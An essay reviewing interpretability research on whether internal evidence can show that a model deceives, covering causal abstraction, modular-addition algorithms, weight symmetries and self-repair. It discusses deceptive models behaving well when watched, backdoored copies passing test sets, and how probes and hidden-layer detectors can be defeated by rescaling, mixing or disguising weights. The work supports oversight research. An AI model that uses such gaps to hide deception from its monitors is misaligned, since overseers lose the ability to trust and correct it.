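Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to behave well when people are watching. He compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He hopes for something like an MRI scan of a model, which could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and bets strongly that researchers will achieve this within five to ten years.

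Amodei also argues that evidence from inside a model is valuable because it is independent of training. Developers train models to produce outputs that look good, so a model might learn to appear well behaved without being so. Internal evidence avoids this problem only if developers do not train on it. Amodei therefore recommends treating it like a hidden exam. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly to pass, and should rarely use the results to adjust its training, because each use reveals a little about the exam.

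This is a strong reason to look inside models, but Amodei still wants to find lying and power-seeking, whichever parts of the network produce them. He disagrees with a purely behavioural approach about which evidence to use, but his criterion is as functional as Farr's. The evidence from inside models is also incomplete. Anthropic's researchers identified over 30 million features (patterns of activity that match recognizable concepts) in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, a scan that found no sign of deception would have left most of the model's concepts unchecked.

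Other researchers study the weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reasons that the weights taken together do everything the network does, so they must contain its mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that activations are only the results of computations, while the weights help to carry them out. Their method splits each of a network's weight matrices, which are grids of numbers, into a sum of many simpler grids. Training pushes these pieces to meet several conditions:

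- Added together, the pieces reproduce the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of the pieces for any particular input.
- Removing any combination of the other pieces leaves the output for that input almost unchanged.

The last condition rules out pieces that fit the data perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works, such as a separate piece invented for each training example to reproduce the network's answer. An automated adversary enforces this condition by searching for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage.

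Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had recognizable functions. One pair detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Editing a single piece changed which emoticons the model predicted. But the results did not fully meet the last condition. On a scale where zero means no change, the adversary could change the model's output by 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320 steps. Pieces that seem unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in combination, which is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to ignore them.

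It is also unclear whether the method would find the mechanisms that matter most for safety. A reader commenting on the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the circuits behind serious deception might be active too often for the method to isolate. The reply was that the method had already found pieces that the model uses on almost every token, but that it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were always active. The compute required is another obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose recovering only the pieces that process chosen inputs. That should take less compute, but an auditor would need to know which inputs to choose.

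Even this method, which studies weights, identifies mechanisms by what they do. A list of weights doesn't show where one mechanism ends and another begins, so the researchers separate mechanisms by their effects on the output.

### The case for studying representations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should start at a higher level. They describe modern networks as complex systems, in which enormous numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no single part contains. Meteorologists, similarly, do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to omit the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

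They also argue that research on mechanisms has produced little for the effort involved. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the task's format changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. Researchers can strengthen or suppress these patterns, and have used them to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. In support, Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that the organization of the parts matters more than any part on its own.

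That is a good reason not to write a rule about one layer. But it does not show that rules should be about representations, because they can have substitutes too, like the many directions for deception that Boxo and colleagues found. The objection about unusual cases also applies to representations, since one direction is an even shorter summary of a network than a diagram of its circuits.

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers need not choose one correct level of description. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Neither description is more real, and the better choice depends on what someone wants to explain or change. A pattern of activity across thousands of neurons can therefore be part of a mechanism, so the two camps disagree less than they appear to.

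### Reaching function through mechanisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) come closest to combining a functional aim with lower-level evidence. They want to know how the parts of a system work together, because that knowledge helps people anticipate what the system will do in new situations. Testing alone cannot provide this knowledge, since there are too many possible inputs.

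Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A tool that highlights the important part of an image could point to the label, but could not explain why the label influenced CLIP more than the fruit did. Researchers then looked inside CLIP and found neurons that responded both to images and to written words. This made the mistake easy to explain and let them predict similar ones.

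Kästner and Crook also describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They traced the circuit that detects curves through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that it combines simple line detectors into detectors for curves. One of them then built a new version, setting the weights by hand to follow the same procedure. It responded to images in much the same way as the original. The researchers had learned about the function from one set of weights, but what they learned was general enough to build it again with different numbers. (Shapiro might not count these circuits as two realizers, since they work in the same way.)

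Kästner and Crook accept that this kind of research is slow and expensive. They hope that findings about one model will often apply to others, because developers increasingly use similar architectures and difficult tasks may have only a few efficient solutions. The evidence on universality bears on whether trained networks do converge on similar solutions.

### From premise 3 to the conclusion

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion mostly works as an argument about criteria. A rule against deception covers every mechanism that produces it, while a rule that bans one mechanism permits all the others. It does not follow that overseers should look only at behaviour. McGrath and Russin made the same point about psychologists and the brain.

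A functional rule usually covers every situation in which someone might use the model, and nobody can observe them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts. An auditor therefore needs a reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones, and knowledge of the mechanism can provide one, as it did for CLIP.

Behavioural evidence also remains necessary because, as Williams and colleagues argue, researchers can discover what a part does only by finding out what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes prompting as most useful at Marr's computational level and mechanistic interpretability as most useful at the implementation level, with the two meeting at the algorithmic level. A deceptive model also differs from a mistaken one at the algorithmic level. *Levels of Analysis for Large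 Language Models* (2025) recommends combining two kinds of internal evidence, maps of the information a model encodes and tests of whether that information plays a causal role.

Multiple realizability weakens some lower-level evidence. Suppose an auditor has shown that a certain circuit makes a particular model deceive its users. If the circuit is still active after an update, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the model still deceives. If the circuit is gone, that is much weaker evidence of honesty, because another circuit may now produce the same behavior. Lower-level evidence is therefore better for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. Finding a similar circuit in a different model is also weaker evidence of deception, because what a circuit does depends on the rest of the model.

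A rule about a substrate can still be justified. Building codes exist so that people can escape from a fire, but they specify the width of doors because inspectors can measure a door and can't test an escape from a real fire. An AI overseer might similarly require a probe's reading to stay below a threshold. This is reasonable if someone has shown that the reading tracks deception in that model, and checks again whenever the model changes. If the model starts to deceive people while the reading stays low, the overseer should replace the probe and keep the rule against deception.

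The argument therefore supports a functional criterion, but overseers can use any evidence that helps show whether a model meets it. They would save a lot of work if they could tell when evidence about one model also applies to another. Sun and Toneva (2026) study a version of this problem, which they call interpretive equivalence, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They ask whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a short description of the procedure behind their decisions on a task. Answering that requires a precise account of when two procedures are the same.

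## What it takes for two networks to compute the same thing

Two networks can compute the same thing in several senses, some much stricter than others. They can match in one sense but differ in another, so anyone who writes a rule about function has to choose which sense to use.

### Five strengths of sameness

| Strength | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Outputs on a test set | Both networks give the same output for every input in a stated set. |
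| Outputs on every input | Both networks give the same output for every input they could receive. |
| Algorithm | One stated series of steps describes how both networks get from input to output, including what happens when someone changes a step partway through. |
| Role of a part | A stated part of one network has the same causes and effects as a stated part of the other, so the same change to either has the same result. |
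| Response to training | The same further training leaves both networks with matching outputs. |

It is easy to find pairs of networks that match in one row of the table and differ in the next. But the rows do not form a strict hierarchy, since two networks with quite different outputs can still share a part that does the same job.

A clean model and a backdoored copy can give the same answers on any test set that leaves out the secret phrase that triggers the backdoor, but their answers differ when someone types that phrase.

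Two programs can give the same output for every input and still use different algorithms. Suppose the task is to check whether a list of ten whole numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. One program sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another looks for duplicates, because ten such numbers with no duplicates must include every number from 1 to 10. Both programs always give the same answer, but only the first produces a sorted list.

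Two networks can follow the same algorithm even though their parts have different roles. Network A from the earlier example doubles its input and then triples the result. A second network also doubles its input, but it stores the result in two hidden nodes and then triples whichever value is larger. For positive inputs, both networks double and then triple. If an engineer sets A's hidden node to zero, A returns 0, but setting one of the second network's hidden nodes to zero doesn't change its output.

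Finally, parts with the same role can respond differently to training. Network A multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, while network B multiplies by 6 and then by 1. Their hidden nodes have the same role, apart from a difference in scale. If the node's value from a run on 5 is copied into a run on 2, either network returns 30. But the networks differ after one step of gradient descent on a single example with an input of 1 and a target of 5 (using half the squared error and a step size of 0.01). Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight in its network. A's weights become 1.97 and 2.98, so A now computes about 5.87x. B's become 5.99 and 0.94, so B computes about 5.63x. The same issue arises in unlearning, where researchers have compared how models with matched outputs later relearn.

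### Testing for a shared algorithm

The main way to test for a shared algorithm is causal abstraction, which checks whether a proposed algorithm correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. A child or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second.

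The test has four steps:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables. Here B1 is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they don't, B2 does the same for the second pair, and the answer C is 1 if B1 equals B2.
2. Map the network's states to those variables, by choosing a part of the network for each variable and a rule for translating its activations into the variable's value.
3. Change a variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network.
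4. Run both and check that the results agree.

The network implements the algorithm if, for every change i in an agreed set,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network (the lower level) and H is the algorithm (the higher level). L_i is the network after change i, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the computation finishes, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

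Geiger and colleagues give a small network that passes. It has four inputs, x1 to x4. Its first hidden layer has four nodes, which hold x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with any negative value replaced by zero. When every input is 0 or 1, the sum of the first two nodes, p, is 0 if x1 = x2 and 1 if not, and the sum of the last two, q, is 0 if x3 = x4 and 1 if not. The later layers compute |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), again replacing a negative result with zero. The mapping sets B1 to 1 if the first two nodes are equal, B2 to 1 if the last two are equal, and C to 1 if the output is zero.

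On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair match and the second don't, so the algorithm gives C = 0. The network has p = 0 and q = 1, so it returns 0.01, which translates to C = 0. We can then replace B1 with its value from a run on 0, 1, 0, 0, whose first pair differ. In the algorithm, B1 becomes 0, which equals B2, so C changes to 1. In the network, copying the first two nodes from the second run makes p equal to 1. The formula then gives −1.98, so the output is zero, which translates to C = 1.

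Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Four binary inputs give 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of runs to try for B1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm produce the same output, and for this network it is 100 per cent.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. When Geiger and other researchers trained a network on this task, they found no group of nodes that corresponded to B1 or B2. The algorithm did fit after they rotated the activations of a hidden layer, which replaces single nodes with weighted sums of many nodes. So whether the network counted as implementing the algorithm depended on what kind of mapping they allowed.

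### Clocks, pizzas and modular addition

The best-known dispute over whether networks share an algorithm concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, and with a modulus of 59, 40 plus 30 is 11. Researchers like the task because they can work out in detail what a small network has learned.

These networks place each number a on a circle, at the angle θa = 2πfa/n. Here n is the modulus, and f, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round the circle. A network uses several frequencies at once. Researchers have proposed two ways in which it might then combine a and b:

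- The clock adds the angles, which gives the point (cos(θa + θb), sin(θa + θb)).
- The pizza adds the points, which gives (cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb).

The clock needs to multiply coordinates, whereas the pizza only needs to add them. The pizza's point lies on the line halfway between the two angles, so its direction still determines the sum. But its distance from the centre is 2|cos((θa − θb)/2)|, so the signal is strong when a and b are close together on the circle and vanishes when they are on opposite sides.

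Zhong, Liu and colleagues claimed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that trained networks use both algorithms. Transformers with ordinary attention learned the clock, and those whose attention weighted every token equally learned the pizza. This looked like a counterexample to the idea that networks trained on the same data end up with similar circuits.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the two are versions of one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both.

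Each frequency in the networks provides a vaguer clue of the same sort, favouring candidates near the right answer on its own circle. The score for a candidate c is roughly the sum of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) over all the frequencies f. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, and a wrong candidate that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of n. They found the pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, under a wide range of training settings. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

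*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, makes the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. In the first layer of both a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, the activations for a given frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape expected from the pizza. The two architectures were also nearly indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. A different design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The group counts this as the same family, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc.

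Part of the difficulty is that the procedures are hard to tell apart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial data from each procedure and found that the formulas for either one explained 81 per cent of the variance in the other's data, so a good fit doesn't identify the procedure. *The Clock and the Pizza* had used another measure, which is higher when the score for the right answer depends less on the distance between a and b. A clock network scored 0.85 and a pizza network 0.17, with the dividing line at 0.6. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990, which suggests the clock. But distance also matters little in the networks that form a torus, so a high score doesn't identify the procedure either.

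Whether the clock and the pizza count as one function or two depends on how finely we describe them, as Bechtel and Mundale said of hunger in octopuses and people. Both add modulo n, and both combine information from several circles. They differ only in a description detailed enough to distinguish adding angles from adding points. We don't need that detail to explain why the network needs several frequencies, but we do need it to predict which sums will fail first in a noisy network, because a pizza network should be most fragile when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle.

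The same question arises for language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on Llama-3.1-8B, which also adds numbers on several circles in parallel. Llama uses the same base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. A small network trained only on months could also use circles and give the same answer as Llama to every question about months, but wrap round at 12 instead of computing the ordinary sum first.

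### When many explanations pass

Showing that a network implements an algorithm would mean more if only one algorithm could pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and try them all. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three nodes each. They searched in two directions:

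- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when everything else was removed. They then listed the ways to read each node in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR.
- Starting from the algorithm, they took a formula for XOR and looked for groups of nodes that matched its intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

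The first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid readings each. The second tested only two formulas, and both passed, with 159 different mappings in total. Some of this variety comes from deciding which activations count as "on". In another XOR network, the same node computed OR with one dividing line between "on" and "off", and "the first input but not the second" with a different dividing line.

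As the networks' hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because in these runs Méloux and colleagues tested only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

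These are toy networks with two inputs, so the data place few limits on what a node could be doing. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might rule out most of the alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should have to show why.

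One reply is that a useful explanation need not be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network both let an overseer predict and control its behaviour, the overseer may not need to choose between them.

This reply works for prediction as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. It is less reassuring if the overseer wants to remove a behaviour by disabling parts of the network. A perfect circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the behaviour may not need it. A tiny network can have 85 such circuits, so disabling the parts of one could leave another intact.

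### When the mapping does the work

Flexible mappings make the problem worse. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits for the task with two pairs. The first checks whether each pair match, then compares the results. The second computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step. It also stores whether the first pair match, but never uses that value. Both circuits give the same answer for every input, and a probe could read "the first pair match" from either. Changing that value affects the answer only in the first circuit.

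A permissive mapping can still make the second circuit count as an implementation of the first one's algorithm. The circuit never computes a separate judgement of the second pair, but the mapping can recover one by comparing the unused record with the final answer. To "set" the first judgement to "match", an experimenter fixes the record and also rewires the final step so that it depends only on the second pair. Every prediction is then correct, although most people would say that the circuit does not use that algorithm.

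Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
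- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer still contains all the information in the input, a complex enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself, so the test provides more evidence about the mapping than about the network.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this. With a nonlinear mapping, the proposed algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before training,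 when their weights were random. A linear mapping came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained version of the largest model.

A perfect mapping may exist but be hard to find. On the task with two pairs, one proposed algorithm stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy even with the nonlinear mapping, apparently because the mapping wasn't large enough. With the Pythia models, the mappings also had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

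The theorem doesn't apply if the mapping must be linear, but Sutter and colleagues find no principled reason to think that networks always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that even a very contrived mapping shows that a system implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping allows someone to control the system. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the system does. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the child should still cope when arrows replace the faces in the original pictures. They argue that predicting the effects of further training requires still more, including an account of how the system learns.

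That is a reasonable standard for an auditor, and some practical checks follow from it. The auditor can choose the type of mapping before looking at the results, then test the mapping on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The auditor can also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network. If the algorithm fits that network just as well, its fit to the trained network is no evidence of what training produced.

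### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva avoid some of these problems by comparing families of networks instead of searching for one correct explanation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks could implement both. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The pair scores 0 if the model's own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as expected by chance.

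They tested the method on checking a list of ten numbers. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. The sorting procedures scored an average of 0.43 for similarity with one another but only 0.01 with the counting procedures. The method can therefore detect partial similarity between procedures, which suits a question whose answer depends on how finely we distinguish procedures.

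On the task with two names, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 across the two families. This gap fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The high average within Pythia also suggests that researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to learn how one with 2.8 billion does the task.

Sun and Toneva support the method with a theory that treats circuits, representations and interpretations as descriptions of one model at different levels of detail. They prove that similar representations imply similar interpretations, and vice versa, but only within margins of error. One margin depends on how much networks that fit the same interpretation can differ. If the interpretation is very vague, or the mapping is unrestricted, almost any network fits, and similar representations guarantee very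 little.

### What a functional rule has to specify

A rule that an updated model must keep the same functional roles as the approved one is therefore incomplete. If "the same functional roles" means the same outputs on a test set, a backdoored update could pass. If it means the same outputs on every input, the rule would exclude the backdoor but could not separate deception from honest error, which can produce the same outputs through different algorithms. So a rule against deception has to specify how finely to describe the algorithm and which mappings an auditor may use to find it.

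The right standard of sameness depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to reuse a repair from one model on another needs to know that the repaired part has the same role in both. If a company releases a model's weights, anyone can train it further, so two versions that behave identically on release day may not be equally safe a month later. A rule for released weights therefore has to cover how models respond to further training and specify which kinds of training it covers.

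## How far identical outputs leave weights and hidden layers free

A network's architecture and weights determine its output for every input, but different weights can produce the same outputs. Networks A and B both compute 6x with different weights, and larger networks can differ in far more ways. The claim that many substrates can implement the same function depends on how much the weights can vary without changing the outputs, and on how much of that variation occurs among trained networks.

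### Swapping and rescaling nodes

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights, called symmetries, that leave its function unchanged. The simplest swaps two nodes in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of 10 nodes can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the same function corresponds to at least that many lists of weights unless some of the nodes are identical.

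Another symmetry is rescaling. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an engineer doubles the weights coming into a ReLU node, the node's value doubles for every input, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works. (Network B is network A rescaled by a factor of 3, although those networks don't need ReLU.) Transformers have a similar symmetry in their attention layers, which compare tokens by multiplying one set of numbers, the queries, by another, the keys. An engineer can transform the queries with any invertible matrix and cancel the effect with a matching change to the keys.

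A node's place in its layer and the scale of its values do not affect what the network does, so by Shapiro's test differences in them do not create a new realizer, just as a difference in colour does not for a corkscrew. A rule over raw weights would still register these differences. If the seventh node swaps places with another, a file comparison reports a mismatch, and a detector set to read the seventh position reads a different node. Other differences are harder to remove, but an auditor can remove these before comparing two networks, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does by first normalizing the weights.

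### Mixing the hidden layer

In a two-layer linear network, which has no ReLU or similar step, the hidden layer is h = W1x and the output is y = W2h. Here x is the input, and W1 and W2 are matrices of weights. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W1 with QW1, and replace W2 with W2Q⁻¹, where Q⁻¹ is the inverse of Q. The product of the two new matrices is

(W2Q⁻¹)(QW1) = W2(Q⁻¹Q)W1 = W2W1

so the output is the same for every input. Swapping and rescaling are special cases in which Q only reorders or stretches the nodes. In general, Q mixes them together.

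Suppose a network adds two numbers. W1 is the identity matrix, which copies the inputs into the hidden layer, and W2 is (1, 1). Let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The new W1 is QW1, which equals Q, and the new W2 is W2Q⁻¹, which equals (1, 0). The first hidden node now holds the sum of the inputs, the second holds the second input, and the output copies the first node.

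Both networks return 1 for each of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the original network, the hidden vectors for these inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, whereas vectors pointing the same way have a cosine of 1. In the new network, the hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. A detector that checks whether the first hidden node is above 0.5 fires only on the first input in the original network, but on both inputs in the new one.

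The new hidden layer keeps all the information in the old one. Subtracting the second node from the first recovers the old value, so an engineer who knows Q can convert the detector. But no test of outputs can reveal Q, because every choice of Q gives the same outputs. A detector on the second node still identifies the second input correctly, but the new network's output doesn't depend on that node.

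### Four classes of solution

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive every set of weights that minimizes a two-layer linear network's training error. They describe each hidden layer with a representational similarity matrix, which records the inner product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. They group the solutions into four classes by which quantities are kept small, as measured by a sum of squares.

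| Class | What the weights minimize besides training error | Does the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | The overall map, W2W1 | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | The hidden activations and the output weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | All the weights | Yes |

The first two classes allow almost any hidden layer. To show this, Braun and colleagues used a task in which the network places items in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that make the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still solves the task, but its similarity matrix does not reflect the hierarchy.

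In the last two classes, the hidden layer has to reflect the task. In a minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy have similar hidden vectors. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities between hidden vectors reflect both the hierarchy and patterns in the raw inputs. Braun and colleagues call these representations "task-specific" and the freely varying ones "task-agnostic".

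Fixing the similarity matrix still does not determine which node holds what, because the whole hidden layer can rotate or reflect without changing the matrix. For the network that adds two numbers, trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest possible weights give both inputs the same hidden vector, since both sum to 1. That vector can point in any direction, so one network could hold the sum in its first node and another in its second. The two have the same similarity matrix, but a detector that reads the first node responds to both inputs in one network and to neither in the other.

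Braun and colleagues also fitted a linear decoder (a probe that predicts values) to a network's hidden layer, then tracked the decoder as they gradually moved the network's weights from one solution to another. The decoder soon became inaccurate, although the network still did the task just as well. People who use detectors to monitor real models need to know how often this happens.

### Which pressures narrow the choice

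Trained networks often have hidden layers that reflect their tasks, so something other than the outputs must favour such layers. Braun and colleagues considered three possible causes in linear networks.

Performance on new data does not constrain the hidden layer, because even the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can have task-agnostic representations.

Two networks that agree on every input also agree on every noisy input, such as a blurred image or a misheard word, so having a more orderly hidden layer doesn't make one of them more robust to input noise. The expected extra error depends only on the size of the overall map W2W1, which is the same for both. Requiring robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, many of which are task-agnostic.

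Noise in the weights is different, because it enters partway through the computation. The output weights multiply any error in W1, and the hidden activations multiply any error in W2. A network with large values in either place amplifies the errors. If the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the part of the expected error that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖²

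where X contains the training inputs and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimize exactly this quantity. Robustness to weight noise therefore forces a network to use a task-specific representation.

In the adding network, the original and the version transformed by Q both score 4 on this measure (2 + 2 and 3 + 1), while the version with the smallest weights scores about 2.83. It is the least sensitive of the three to weight noise, although all three are equally sensitive to input noise.

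This result limits what we can conclude from the elephant. Weights and hidden layers can vary while outputs stay the same, but any pressure to keep weights small, or to make the network tolerate errors in them, removes much of this freedom. Separate networks under this pressure tend to represent the same task in similar ways. Developers often apply such pressure by penalizing large weights during training, and gradient descent may favour small weights even without a penalty. Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of some training methods, not a general principle. An overseer who relies on this bias needs evidence that it affected the model in question.

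### Networks with nonlinear steps

ReLU removes much of the freedom to mix nodes. If the hidden nodes of the adding network use ReLU, the original and transformed versions no longer compute the same function. For the input (1, −1), the original's hidden values (1, −1) become (1, 0), so it returns 1. The transformed version's hidden values (0, −1) become (0, 0), so it returns 0.

But an engineer could also change the hidden layer by adding a third node to the original network, with incoming weights of 10 and 10 and an outgoing weight of 0. The output can't change, because the new node's activation is multiplied by 0. Yet the hidden vectors for the two unit inputs become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99.

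Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that a broad class of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. They separate each similarity matrix into an essential part, which the function requires, and an auxiliary part, which it does not. The auxiliary part can be larger in networks with more spare nodes. In networks that solve XOR, they found pairs that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also found pairs with highly correlated matrices that compute different functions. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights again leaves only one possible matrix, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

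Braun and colleagues tested their results on networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden nodes, starting from small weights, and its hidden layer reflected the ten digits. They then found new weights that made the activations for 1,024 training images collectively resemble a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted digit. The exact outputs were allowed to change in this test, but the researchers could also disguise the task structure with changes that preserved the function exactly.

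The results for noise also carried over. Braun and colleagues took networks trained from eight random starting points and rescaled their nodes, added idle nodes or duplicated existing ones. Weight noise harmed all three kinds of altered network sooner than the originals, though the networks with duplicated nodes suffered less because errors in the copies partly averaged out. Input noise harmed none of the three more than the originals. It did more harm only to networks whose weights had been changed in input directions absent from the training images, and those networks matched the originals only on inputs like the training data.

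Adding an idle node, like reordering the nodes, does not create a new realizer. It can still defeat a criterion based on the similarity of hidden layers, which would count the idle node as a large difference. The elephants show that someone could disguise a small network's hidden layer without changing its answers. Because they came from a deliberate search, they do not show that ordinary training would produce anything similar. For language models, there are theorems about how far the full distribution of outputs restricts the representations.

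An overseer can infer more from matching weights than from matching outputs. A finding about one model applies to another if both have the same architecture and weights and run in the same way. If only their outputs match, a finding about outputs still carries over, but a finding about a particular node or direction might not.

### Self-repair within one network

The problem also arises within a single network. When researchers disable one part, the rest often makes up for some of the loss, which they call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

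Researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because the later layers also lose information they relied on.

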